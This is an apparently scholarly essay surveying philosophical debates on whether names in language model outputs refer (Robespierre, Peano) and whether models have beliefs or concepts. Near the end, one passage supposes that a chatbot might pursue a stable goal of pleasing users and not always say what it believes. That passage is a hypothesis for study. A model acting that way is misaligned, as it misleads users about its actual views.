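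Koch gives a similar example in which the speaker does not need to make a claim. Martha has lived for years among an isolated people and had never heard of Barack Obama until a conspiracy theorist told her that he was not born in the United States. She can now ask whether that is true, who Obama is, or whether he is still alive. Her questions are about Obama, although the only thing she has heard about him is false.

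If Luke and Martha can refer despite knowing so little, the octopus's ignorance of coconuts does not show that its word "coconut" fails to refer. The sceptic's description of the training data also leaves out the history of the words. Mandelkern and Linzen note that people used the words in a model's inputs to refer to things. If developers train a model on the sentence Luke read, and it then outputs "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", the name "Peano" in the output has the same history as the name in Luke's message.

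### Belonging to a speech community

Mandelkern and Linzen say that a model's "Peano" refers to Peano if the model belongs to a linguistic community whose uses of "Peano" trace back to him. Luke meets this condition, but the picnic ants do not. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model seems closer to Luke because it takes part in conversations in ordinary ways, but they call this only prima facie evidence that it belongs to the community.

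Mandelkern and Linzen consider whether membership in a linguistic community might require drawing the usual inferences. Someone who cannot tell elms from beeches still knows that an elm is a tree, and perhaps a speaker who did not know even that would not count as using the English word. But a language model should meet this requirement easily, because it learns connections between words best. Another worry is that the training data come from many communities, so it might be unsettled whom some of the model's names refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen accept this and add that it is also true of people, on a smaller scale.

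The last example is Izzy, a man who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages from his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it well and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would presumably say that he has joined the speech community and is referring to Peano.

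Izzy is about as cut off from the world as a model trained on text, so if his words refer, isolation alone doesn't stop a model's words from referring. But Izzy has a human brain, and he presumably wants someone to let him out. Someone who thinks membership requires wants and intentions can accept that Izzy is a member and deny that the model is.

The condition is therefore only as clear as the notion of a speech community, and Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge in a note that their use of the term is idealised and somewhat underspecified. If membership requires only picking up words from members and using them in fluent conversation, current chatbots are members. If it also requires an intention to speak as the other members do, whether chatbots qualify depends on whether a model can have such an intention, or can do without one.

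### The intention to keep a name's reference

Kripke requires that someone who learns a name intend to keep its reference. This excludes cases like that of a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. His use of the name has a causal history that leads back to the emperor, but he is talking about the aardvark.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that referring more plausibly requires only that speakers intend a word to refer to whatever its history in the community makes it refer to. The requirement cannot be that they intend it to refer to whoever fits their beliefs. Luke wants to speak truly, so in that sense he intends "Peano" to refer to whoever proved incompleteness, but it doesn't. The intention need not be conscious, since small children use names successfully and could say little about speech communities. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have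 such an implicit intention. Someone might argue that it can't because intending requires consciousness or goals of one's own, but they warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

#### Letting the design do the work

Koch assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states. This makes his task harder, and the philosopher Fintan Mallory had already raised the obvious objection that, however a chatbot's output is connected to its training data, the chatbot does not make that connection by intentionally repeating what others said.

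Koch replies that a speaker does not need this intention every time she uses a name. People mostly use names automatically. Someone who says "Obama was elected twice" may intend to convey something about Obama, but she does not also form an intention to use the name as the people who taught it to her did. Koch argues that once a speaker has learned a name, it keeps its reference as long as she does not intend to use it differently. Kipper and Soysal object that a speaker could then never change a name's reference after learning it. Koch answers that she can change it by forming a conflicting intention, but this does not mean she needs a matching intention to keep it the same. A model without intentions has no conflicting ones, so on this view a name keeps its reference in the model's later uses.

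Koch accepts that when someone learns a name, something has to make their use of it continuous with earlier use. In people, this is the intention to refer to what earlier users referred to. In a model, he thinks, the design does it, because developers build language models to apply words as the training texts apply them. Kripke introduced the intention to exclude cases like that of a person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. Koch's idea is that building a system that cannot depart from earlier use in this way also excludes such cases.

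That is too strong as it stands. A user can tell a chatbot that her aardvark is called "Napoleon", and it will use the name for the animal until the conversation ends. But Koch can answer this, since he allows that a chatbot can borrow a name from a user's message for the length of a chat. Here the user has started a new practice of using the name, and the chatbot follows her.

A more serious question is whether following the patterns in a text is enough for a model to refer to the same things the text does. On Twin Earth, people could have written exactly the same texts about a different revolutionary, and training on them would have produced the same weights. The patterns therefore can't determine whom "Robespierre" refers to. Koch's view doesn't require them to, because it holds that the reference comes from the people who wrote the texts. On this view, the design only has to ensure that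 the model continues their practice instead of starting a new one.

#### Other ways to do without it

Gareth Evans and Michael Devitt gave different causal theories, partly because a name's reference can change without anyone intending it. The usual example is "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a misunderstanding. Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that speakers associate with it. For Evans this information consisted of beliefs and similar states, which would exclude models if they have no mental states. Koch suggests a broader reading, since a notebook can also contain the information that Obama is a former president. In a model, the information associated with "Obama" might be data about which words tend to surround the name. These data come from people's writing, so the name in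 the output refers to whoever was the dominant source of what those people associated with it. This changes Evans's theory considerably but keeps the causal part.

Jessica Pepp holds, more radically, that a speaker can borrow a name's reference without the kind of intention Kripke describes. Emma Borg appeals to deference to the linguistic community. Putnam also relies on deference. On his view, a person who can't tell elms from beeches can still say something false by calling an elm a beech, because she leaves it to experts to settle which trees the word applies to. Whether a model can defer in this sense is disputed, since deferring seems to require an intention. But deference can also be understood without involving the model's mind. If a chatbot calls an elm a beech, people who know trees will correct it, and everyone will accept their use of "beech" as the standard.

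### Does a word's history settle what it refers to?

Ostertag objects to an earlier step in the externalist argument, the view that a word's natural history grounds its reference. He calls this view "naive externalism" and argues that it fails even for human speakers.

He begins with the view that explaining why something is so always means explaining why it is so rather than something else. The explanation has to cite a difference. For instance, only people with untreated syphilis get paresis, and only about one in ten of them do. Suppose John has paresis, and José and Maryan have never had syphilis. John's untreated syphilis explains why he has paresis and they don't, but not why he has it and another person with untreated syphilis doesn't.

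The history of the word "water" on Earth explains why it refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, because only H₂O was present when people there used the word. But that history cannot explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, since oxygen is part of H₂O and was present on all the same occasions.

Appealing to experts does not obviously help. Chemists who use "water" in the presence of H₂O are also in the presence of oxygen. Nor do they use the word only for pure samples, since they also ask for glasses of drinking water. Their standards vary even in the laboratory, where a chemist will accept a mixture of isotopes for a warm water bath that she would reject for an isotopically sensitive experiment. An externalist would have to say which uses the rest of the community defers to, and Ostertag doubts that anyone can do this without bringing back the beliefs and abilities that naive externalism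 was supposed to avoid.

A similar problem arises for names. When Peano's parents named him, his left foot was present too, and the causal history alone doesn't explain why "Peano" refers to the man and not the foot. Presumably it refers to the man because his parents meant to name a person. But if their intention fixed the reference, Luke doesn't have to fix it again when he reads the name, and it is hard to see why a model should have to. Ostertag's argument is therefore much stronger against a theory of how names first get their reference than against a theory of how later users inherit it.

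Ostertag accepts that no principled barrier stops models' outputs from referring if models can have referential intentions, or if deference to other people's usage is not essential to reference, but he has doubts about both conditions. He acknowledges that Mandelkern and Linzen do not explicitly endorse naive externalism, though he thinks they offer it as a promising route to their conclusion. Their condition about speech communities requires more than a causal history, so their remaining disagreement with Ostertag is mostly about intentions.

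### How many words does the argument cover?

Baggio and Murphy object in *On the referential capacity of language models* that the externalist argument covers only a narrow class of words. Names and words for natural kinds, such as "Peano" and "water", may trace back to things in the world. But it is hard to say what "democracy" or "love" traces back to, unless it is a concept in people's minds. "Here" usually refers to the place where the speaker is, and it isn't clear where a language model is. We often can't tell who "us" and "them" are without knowing whom the speaker has in mind.

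Koch extends his argument beyond names. He follows Christian Nimtz and Sally Haslanger, who argue that people can introduce many words by pointing to examples and applying each word to everything of the same type. On this view, "money" and "point guard" can work much as "water" does, and a model can inherit their reference in the same way. The extended argument does not cover "here" and "us". But names matter most for beliefs about particular people, and Baggio and Murphy allow that externalist reasoning applies to names, if it applies to anything.

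They also have a deeper objection, that people use words to refer to things but the words themselves do not refer. People can refer because they have intentions and mental models of the world. On this view, Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader the same data, and the difference is in the reader, who suspects that a person with something to say is behind Luke's message.

Baggio and Murphy imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell English sentences, yet as fluent and accurate as a model trained on Wikipedia. They consider it fairly obvious that such a model would have no philosophical significance. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree about this model, because nobody used the trails to refer to anything, so there is no reference for it to inherit. Externalists should expect that two models could produce the same sentences but only one model's sentences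 would be about Peano.

Baggio and Murphy nonetheless want people to be able to check whether a chatbot's statements are true. If a model's output "Peano taught in Bologna" were not about anyone, it would be false only under some reader's interpretation, and people would be left arguing about interpretations. They propose that the output is *about* Peano, even though neither the model nor its words refer to him, because its subject matter is the same as if a person had written it.

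It isn't clear that this differs much from what they reject. Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that the name in the model's output is connected to Peano in the way that matters for truth and falsity, not that the model itself refers to anyone. If the sentence is false because of where Peano taught, the name in it seems to do what most philosophers call referring.

### Grammar and the designers' purposes

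Mitchell Green agrees that names in a model's output refer, but he thinks there is an easier way to show it. He adapts J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which he defines as producing words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. A person can say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb, and Green says that "mbwa" still refers to dogs when she says it. Dust that settles on a countertop in the shape of the same letters contains no words, because grammar had nothing to do with how it settled. Language models are highly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they produce real words with the usual meanings.

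Green prefers this account to Koch's because he doubts that models apply words in "just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Models represent words as lists of numbers, which people do not appear to do. A person can also look at a beach ball and call it red, which a model that cannot see cannot do.

In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that he was describing what developers build models to do, and that very different mechanisms can do it. He also doesn't think a speaker has to recognise a thing by sight, or be able to perform every kind of speech act, to use its name. This seems right, given what Luke can do with "Peano".

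One of Koch's two objections to Green's alternative is that phatic acts require intentions. Austin said that a speaker must utter words *as* belonging to a language, and someone who coughs and happens to make a sound just like "go" has not said "go". Since Green and Koch both assume that models have no intentions, Green's argument seems to fail by its own standards. The objection is awkward for Koch, though, because he lets a model's design replace the intention that Kripke required, and Green could let it replace the one that Austin required.

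The other objection is better. Suppose a fluent English speaker makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and uses it in a grammatical sentence, unaware that someone has that name. He is not talking about her. Grammar is the same for every name, so it cannot connect a name to a particular person. To explain why "Peano" refers to Peano, Green would have to add something about the history of the name, and so rely on much of what he hoped to avoid.

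The essay *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's output is true or false because of the purpose its developers designed it for. The essay denies that any chain of names runs through training. On this account, training treats text purely as data about sequences of words, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in a shelf of philosophy books without regard to what the sentences mean. But developers designed chatbots to give true answers to questions, just as people designed thermostats to display true statements about the temperature. The essay concludes that an accidental duplicate of a chatbot, with no designers and no training on human writing, would not be telling anyone truths.

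The author supports the claim about training partly by asking ChatGPT how it works, but grants that ChatGPT cannot introspect, so this evidence is weak. The comparison with counting is also misleading, because the weights that affect a model's sentences about Peano depend on what people wrote about Peano, whereas a count of "and" gives no information about Kant.

The author's best example suggests that designers' purposes are not enough to determine what a name refers to. A father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account and receive messages from a bank that begin "Message for SAMUEL". Nobody at the bank is thinking of either of them, yet the name in a given message refers to only one of them. The author attributes this to the shared purposes of the bank and its customers, but those purposes are the same for every customer. A message is about the father because he typed his name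 into a form and the bank's computer passed it on. Similarly, the developers' wish for true answers does not by itself single out Peano, but the history of his name could.

### The argument that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject all these routes to reference. Their argument has two premises:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it has certain intentions and other attitudes.
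2. Language models do not have those attitudes.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally takes her to be talking about it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that she has said something false. If so, Sita's intention settled what "bat" meant, even though the other meaning fit the situation better.

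Pronouns raise the same issue. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and the glasses could belong to either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the more general point that marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves, and that any string could have meant something else under other conventions. "Boot" means footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also mean the storage space at the back of a car. They argue that a speaker's intention is needed to determine which conventions apply to what she says. The intention can be implicit. It is enough that a thought about the animal causes Sita to say "bat".

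Names are ambiguous too. Maximilien Robespierre and his younger brother Augustin, also a revolutionary, were guillotined on the same day, so "Robespierre was executed in 1794" is true of both. When a historian writes the sentence, it is about whichever brother she has in mind. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, when a model outputs the sentence, nothing determines which brother it is about.

But their examples do not establish this. Sita's case shows at most that a speaker's intention overrides the most natural interpretation when the two conflict. It does not show that, when there is no intention, the surrounding words and the usual conventions cannot determine what a name refers to. If a chatbot has written three paragraphs about the leader of the Committee of Public Safety, those paragraphs may be enough to make the next "Robespierre" refer to Maximilien. And even if nothing settles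 which of two brothers an isolated sentence is about, the sentence is still much closer to having a meaning than the ants' trail is.

Jumbly Grindrod's work also bears on the first premise. He argues that philosophers should judge models' words by theories of linguistic content rather than theories of mental content. A theory of mental content has to explain how a thinker's states come to be about anything, while a theory of linguistic content can start from a language that people already speak. If millions of people already use the name "Robespierre", it is less obvious that a mind must contribute something to each new occurrence.

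Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by describing how models work. Before a model processes text, a program splits it into tokens, which are strings chosen for their frequency rather than their meaning. The model represents "bat" by the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the word is about animals or sport. The same kind of network can process protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in it marks its vectors as standing for words. Developers train the model to predict tokens, so any implicit intention it has would be to predict tokens. It also picks each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question inconsistently on different occasions. By contrast, when Sita gives someone directions from Jackson Heights to New York University, she understands the question, remembers the route and says what she remembers.

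Some of these reasons are weaker than they look. A model starts with one vector for "bat", but a transformer, the kind of network behind most current chatbots, recomputes the vector at each layer using the words around it. "Bat" therefore ends up with different vectors in a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket. Tokens are also often meaningful. In an example from Baggio and Murphy, the program that prepares text for GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". Inferring from the training objective that a model can intend only to predict tokens is close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. These points don't show that models have implicit intentions, but they do mean the second premise needs more support.

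Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. They agree that a person can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, but they deny that acquiring the name from a community is enough. They argue that the speaker must also intend to defer to that community, and they cite Kripke's example of a man who names his pet aardvark "Napoleon". But this man fails to refer to the emperor because he has decided to use the name for something else. The example shows that a conflicting intention can break the chain of reference. It leaves open whether the chain also breaks when the speaker has no intention either way, and Koch denies that it does.

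Their conclusion is also less drastic in practice than it sounds. They accept that people can get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a chatbot's output, but they have to give up the idea that a chatbot's sentence about a real person is literally false when it gets the facts wrong.

The case for reference is good for ordinary names that occur often in the training text, and it is strongest if a name can keep its reference without each user of the name having to form a new intention to refer. The case is weaker for names that several people share, and it does not cover "here" or "us".

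### From the word to the model

Even if "Robespierre" in a model's output refers to Robespierre, it does not follow that the model believes anything about him. Koch assumes that models have no mental states, so if his argument for reference works, names can refer in the output of a system that has no beliefs.

Kripke distinguished what a speaker's words refer to from what the speaker means to refer to by using them. These are usually the same, but they differ if someone sees Smith in the distance, mistakes him for Jones and says "Jones is raking the leaves." The name refers to Jones, though in a sense the speaker is talking about Smith. Koch is inclined to think that a model always refers to whatever its words refer to, but he doesn't argue for this. In the bank's email, the word "Samuel" refers to the father, but the computer that sent the message doesn't refer to him and has no beliefs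 about him.

The difference is easy to overlook with Luke because he also has the belief. He reads that Peano proved incompleteness and comes to believe it. Asked in an exam, he would answer "Peano" and be surprised to lose the mark. The history of the name explains why his belief is about Peano and not Gödel, but not why he has a belief at all, which depends on what Luke was like before he had heard of either man.

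## If the names refer, does the model itself have beliefs about what they name?

A system can produce names that refer to people without having any beliefs about those people. A photocopy of *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about pesticides, means what the book means. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who think that language models' outputs mean nothing, accept this, because the copier preserves the meaning that Carson's intentions gave the original. The names in the copy still refer, but the copier has no beliefs about the people they name.

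To have a belief about Robespierre, a system would need an inner state that carries information about him, that the system uses as information about him, and that can be wrong about him. When the copier copies a page about Robespierre, the pattern of electric charge on its drum does vary with what is on the page. But the copier uses that pattern only to put toner on paper, as it would with a page of wallpaper samples, and it never combines information from different pages. It also can't be wrong about Robespierre. If it smudges "1794" into "1791", the paper has a mistake on it, but the copier has not mistaken the year of his death.

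### The dominant source

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) proposes a way for an inner state to be about a particular person. In its main example, an imaginary program called SmartCredit gives Lucie, a mortgage applicant, a credit score of 550, and the bank turns her down. SmartCredit may not have classed Lucie herself as high risk, though it is natural to say that it has. The name "Lucie" may play almost no part in the computation, which works on a long list of data about her finances and her social media accounts. Perhaps the output means only "something with all these properties is high risk", and the bank assumes that Lucie is the one who has them. In the terms used so far, that would be a descriptive belief at best.

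Cappelen and Dever see two difficulties with this reading. The list may become too long and complicated for anyone to grasp, and then nobody can check whether Lucie fits it. Also, some of the data will often be false of her. If one address on her record is wrong, there may be nobody with all the listed properties.

They therefore turn to mental files, using a version that is mostly Recanati's. In this version, a file is about Lucie because of an external relation to her, and it would still be about her if everything in it were false. Recanati requires the relation to be "epistemically rewarding", meaning it lets the thinker gain information from the object. Seeing someone is the standard example. But people can think about Cicero, whom nobody alive has seen, so hearing about someone must count too.

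SmartCredit can't see or hear. Cappelen and Dever reply that existing externalist theories describe how humans happen to be connected to things, and that philosophers should not treat the human details as requirements. Creatures who learned about the world only by telepathy could surely use a name for Lucie, and denying this on the grounds that they don't perceive her would be parochial. Philosophers should instead look for the general relation of which human perception and testimony are examples. As a principle of interpretation, Cappelen and Dever propose preferring the relation that would give the people who interpret the system the most knowledge.

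They settle on a relation adapted from Evans's view that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information associated with it. On their version, a system can denote whatever is the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. If Lucie is the dominant source of SmartCredit's data, the output is about her, and the wrong address is misinformation about her.

This gives a quick answer for Robespierre, since most of what the training text contains under his name comes from him, through many writers. It fits Lucie less well than Cappelen and Dever suggest. SmartCredit's programmers trained it on millions of older cases, and it received Lucie's data only when she applied. The principle would cover her only if it included information that arrives while the system is in use.

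The telepath example is a good reason to think that reference does not require perception. But telepaths already have minds, so the example doesn't help to decide whether a dominant source is enough for a system that may not have a mind.

Cappelen and Dever require more than denotation. A system that denotes both Lucie and the property of being high risk might have only a list of two items. It must also predicate the property of her. They suggest that an inner act counts as predication if its function is to produce judgements that guide action. In their example, trainers teach a wasp to find explosives by lacing TNT with sugar. By flying to an object, the wasp groups it with things that smell of TNT, and it then looks for sugar there. SmartCredit's score also leads to an action, but the bank takes that action by refusing the loan. It is much less clear whether SmartCredit has made a judgement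 that guides anything it does itself.

### Two people in one file

The principle is harder to apply when a system has confused its sources. Suppose a model's training text contains two people named Nora Pelling, an architect in Leeds and a cellist in Toronto. The model merges them, so however a user words the question, it describes one woman who designs libraries and plays the cello. Of its 100 items of information about "Nora Pelling", 70 come from the architect and 30 from the cellist, and each is true of the woman it came from. If we assume for the sake of argument that the model has beliefs, does it have a false belief about the architect or a true belief about the cellist when it outputs "Nora Pelling plays the cello"?

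If dominance were decided by counting items, the belief would be about the architect. The model would have 70 true beliefs and 30 false ones about her, and none about the cellist. The principle about knowledge seems to support this answer too, because if the file were about the cellist, only 30 of the 100 items would be true.

But Evans denied that dominance is only a matter of quantity, and Cappelen and Dever agree that some information weighs more. Suppose the architect's 70 items are mostly dull planning notices, while the cellist's 30 cover her whole career. If each of the cellist's items weighs *w* times as much as one of the architect's, the cellist dominates when

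30*w* > 70,

that is, when *w* is greater than about 2.33. With *w* = 3, the totals are 90 for the cellist and 70 for the architect. The file is then about the cellist, and most of what is in it is false. Cappelen and Dever give no way to calculate *w*, so their principle does not settle the case.

They do say that dominance depends on the interests of the people who use the system. In one of their examples, users give a system economic data about the United States, and it gradually comes to focus on the data from California. Its verdict is that the economy is doing well. Whether that verdict is about the country or the state may depend on whether users care more about precise or general knowledge.

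This is a reasonable rule for interpreting outputs but a strange account of belief. Suppose a builders' association and an orchestra each use a copy of the model that confuses the two Nora Pellings. The builders' copy would have beliefs about the architect and the orchestra's copy about the cellist, although both copies have the same weights and training. What a person's beliefs are about doesn't normally change because someone else takes an interest in them.

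Evans's "Madagascar" example is similar in one way. On his account, the name moved from the African mainland to the island because the island became the main source of people's information. Cappelen and Dever cite another of his examples, in which a youth nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his village. Many years later a stranger settles there, and the old villagers mistake him for the youth. At first their information about "Turnip" comes mainly from the youth. As they see more of the newcomer, he becomes the dominant source, and the name comes to refer to him.

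In both of Evans's cases, the name has one bearer first, and later information displaces that bearer. Both Nora Pellings have the name from the beginning, and the model learns about them together. The verdict on "Madagascar" does not carry over, because there is no earlier reference to displace. The cases would be more alike if the developers later trained the model on another 100 items about the cellist. She would then be the source of 130 items, compared with the architect's 70, and the file would plausibly have shifted to her even if it had started out about the architect.

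A chain of names does not settle the original question either, because the name in the model's output descends from both women's names. Perhaps the belief is about neither woman, or it is unsettled which one it is about. The problem is not special to models, since someone who has mixed up two colleagues for years is in much the same position. But it means the dominant-source principle gives a clear answer only when one source clearly dominates, as Robespierre does.

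Hattiangadi and Schoubye think such confusion is the normal case. A model has a single vector for "Muhammad", a name shared by millions of people, so the vector may have no dominant source. Or the dominant source may be a famous boxer, in which case a model that tells a bank customer named Muhammad his credit score will be referring to the boxer. But this absurd result follows only if the file is the vector the model starts with. The model recomputes that vector using the surrounding words, so it can end up in different states for the boxer and the bank customer. In the model that confuses the two Nora Pellings, these later states don't differ. How often real models confuse people in this way is an empirical question.

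### The vector grounding problem

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's deeper objection is that an effect does not always represent its cause. The sun is the dominant causal source of sunburn, but burnt skin has no beliefs about the sun. If a model's vectors carry no information, having a dominant source will not make them representations.

*The Vector Grounding Problem*, by Coelho Mollo and Millière, addresses what else is needed. The title adapts Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem. Harnad asked how the symbols in an older kind of AI program could mean anything except through the people who interpret them. A similar question arises for language models, which work with vectors instead of symbols. If a model is trained only on text, are its vectors ever about dogs or elections, or only about patterns in text?

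Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds of grounding and treat referential grounding, the connection between a representation and what it represents, as fundamental. They do so because Harnad's problem was mainly about this connection, and because other things that might seem to ground a system do not guarantee it. A model that takes in images may represent only patterns of pixels. A language model that sends commands to a robot does not gain the ability to refer just because the robot moves. They conclude that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding.

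Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a causal link that carries information is necessary, together with a suitable history of selection. Text can provide the link because its writers live in the world and write about what they find there. People also depend on long causal chains to learn about quarks or ancient cities. But Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that a model trained on text depends on such chains completely, and that this is a substantial difference.

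Their main argument about selection concerns the later stage of training, when developers reward accurate answers. Suppose one of a model's inner states makes it more likely to give 1794 as the year of Robespierre's death, and another favors 1789. Rewarding true answers strengthens the first state's influence and weakens the second's. Which answer is true depends on when Robespierre died, not on how people tend to finish the sentence, so the first state survives because it carries information about the world. Carrying that information is its function, and unlike the copier, it can be in error, because it fails at that function if it leads to the wrong year.

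They are more tentative about whether predicting text could be enough on its own. The best examples of this working are board games, where a model has to keep track of the board to predict legal moves. Robespierre is a harder case, because a state that tracks what people write about him will predict text at least as well as one that tracks the man himself, and better wherever many writers share a mistake.

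Developers may have rewarded some correct answers about Robespierre, but surely not about every minor deputy of the French Revolution. In those cases, training presumably selects for a general ability to answer accurately about whoever a name stands for. So, as with natural selection, something else has to explain which person a state is about, such as the history of the name or the source of the information.

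Copying raises a further difficulty, because a company usually trains a model once and then copies its weights to many machines. Cappelen and Dever imagine that a network in Oslo learns to recognise ducks and someone emails a copy to Austin. They ask whether the copy's states are also about ducks. If they aren't, hardly any chatbot people use has states about Robespierre, since most run on copies. It seems better to say that the copy inherits its states' functions, as an animal inherits the function of its heart. The duplicate, whose weights match by chance, inherits nothing. Cappelen and Dever suspect that some questions about what counts as preserving reference will have no answer until people settle on how to talk about such systems.

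Coelho Mollo and Millière summarise their argument in a blog post. In a comment on the post, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding causal complexity changes nothing in principle. Another reader, Wojciech Kryszak, adds that engineers also tune ordinary feedback controllers to guide successful behaviour. These are good objections to the view that referential grounding amounts to understanding, but Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that a system can have states with content without having a mind. If their argument succeeds, a language model can represent Robespierre in a way that a copier cannot, but it might still not believe anything about him.

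They also warn that a model's contents may not match human concepts. A state that helps a model answer questions about Robespierre might track something people have no word for, such as a useful mixture of the man, his allies and the period.

### From representation to belief

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein are fairly confident that models represent the world, but they leave open whether models have beliefs and desires. The representations they mean are activations, the temporary numbers a network computes while it processes a text. They compare what researchers have found in models to five conditions from philosophical theories of representation. The last column of the table applies each condition to Robespierre, whom Goldstein and Levinstein do not discuss.

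| Condition on an inner state | Why Goldstein and Levinstein think models meet it | What it leaves open about Robespierre |
|---|---|---|
| It carries information about the world | Researchers can predict facts about what a text describes from the activations alone | One state can carry information about two people |
| It affects behaviour | Altering the activations changes the output in the expected way | The state might be about writing on Robespierre, not about him |
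| It takes part in something like ordinary reasoning | Some models keep track of a changing situation, such as a game, and cope with new cases | Reasoning about him may be patchy |
| Its relations to other states mirror relations in the world | Models' states for colour words resemble people's judgements of how similar the colours are | Other people might stand in the same relations |
| A process of selection produced it | Training keeps weights that reduce error | Training may select only a general ability |

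One objection to the claim that models represent the world is that things in the world, such as cats, never directly cause a model's activations, because text always comes in between. Goldstein and Levinstein give two replies. First, cats cause the activations indirectly, because they cause people to write about cats and this writing shapes the activations. Second, a representation need not be an effect of what it represents. A fall in air pressure causes both a barometer's reading and the storm that follows, and the reading represents the storm without being caused by it. The first reply is enough for Robespierre, because he also caused people to write about him.

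Goldstein and Levinstein also have no firm view on whether the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment can represent the catapult that one of the islanders invents and describes. They say the octopus might form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. But they don't claim to have much direct evidence that language models form explicit hypotheses of this kind.

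The evidence about reasoning is mixed. Some models that learn "A is B" cannot then use "B is A". If a model had a single file on a person, it should be able to find the information starting from either A or B. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that such failures may mean the representations are very complex and sensitive to context rather than absent. They also accept that the conditions come in degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them to some extent.

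#### Why the case for belief is weaker

Most theories of belief connect it with desire and action. According to interpretationists, a system's desires are the goals that its behaviour promotes, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the behaviour to promote those goals. On this view, a single output is not enough to show what a system believes. Suppose a user mentions that Robespierre died in 1794, and a chatbot agrees. This suggests that the chatbot believes he died then if it aims to tell the truth, but only that it believes the user wants agreement if it aims to please the user.

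Goldstein and Levinstein aren't worried by the doubt that a system that only produces text can act, since they see no reason why a person who could act only through text would lack beliefs. Models also adjust their strategies in bargaining games, and coding agents plan, test and correct long pieces of work. But a user sets the agent's goals, each session typically starts without memory of the last, and the agent's tendencies come from several stages of training and several sets of instructions that may conflict. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that many systems now include external memory. That reduces the memory problem, but makes it less clear whether the model or the larger system would have the beliefs.

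Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a question can change how a model behaves, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal. They suggest two replies that deserve more work. One is that every conversation involves a different agent with its own beliefs and desires. In that case, "the model believes that Robespierre was executed in 1794" is a loose way to talk about many short-lived believers, who may disagree. The other is that there is one agent with a stable goal, such as pleasing users, and that it does not always say what it believes. Either reply might defend the claim that there are beliefs, but each makes a chatbot's answers weaker evidence of what those beliefs are.

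Grace Helton argues that a belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence against it. This raises a further difficulty, because a model's weights stay fixed when people use it. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model can still adapt to new information within a conversation, so its activations could meet Helton's requirement even if its weights do not. But if only activations can be beliefs, a model that nobody is using has no beliefs about Robespierre, while a historian presumably keeps her beliefs about him when she is asleep.

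They think the question is easier for representationalists, who hold that a belief is an inner state with the right content and role in the system. Researchers can inspect every activation in a model, which nobody can do with a brain. But if a state guides behaviour when a question is worded one way and not when it is worded another, it may not have the right role.

### Do models have concepts?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject even the claim that models represent particular people. They imagine Lucy, who learns Peano's name from an unreliable web page, much as Luke does. They say she acquires a concept of Peano by reading the page. She can combine this concept with others to form beliefs, and it explains why she later uses his name. If she then gave the name to her pet aardvark, explaining her talk about the animal would require a second concept.

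Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model can acquire concepts in this way. In their view, its vectors encode which tokens tend to occur together, but not that some sequences of tokens stand for objects. So the model has no information about Peano, and the file Cappelen and Dever describe is empty. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that there is no reason to think a model gets concepts from its data until someone explains how it could.

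Much of this disagreement comes from different uses of the word "information". Cappelen and Dever use it to mean, roughly, data that came from a person. Goldstein and Levinstein mean a statistical connection between an inner state and some fact. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require the system itself to treat the data as being about an object. A trained model has information about Peano in the first sense, and very probably in the second, but neither guarantees the third. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that a dominant source does not provide information in their sense.

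However, they mostly describe what Lucy's concepts do, and researchers can look for something in a model that does the same things. For example, a user could tell a chatbot that her aardvark is also called Peano, and later ask which Peano eats termites and which one taught in Turin. If the chatbot kept the two apart through a long conversation because it had separate inner states for them, those states would be doing much of what Lucy's two concepts do. This would not prove that the chatbot has concepts, but it would begin to provide the explanation that Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask for.

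### Explaining belief away

A sceptic can accept that a chatbot would pass the aardvark test and still deny that it has concepts, because there is another explanation of how it passed. Lisa Titus takes this approach, arguing that statistics about how words occur together explain the behaviour that makes models seem to understand. Applied to Robespierre, the argument would go like this:

1. The statistics of the training text explain why the model outputs "Robespierre was executed in 1794".
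2. If we can explain an output without supposing that the model has a belief, the output is not evidence of a belief.
3. So the output is not evidence that the model believes Robespierre was executed in 1794.

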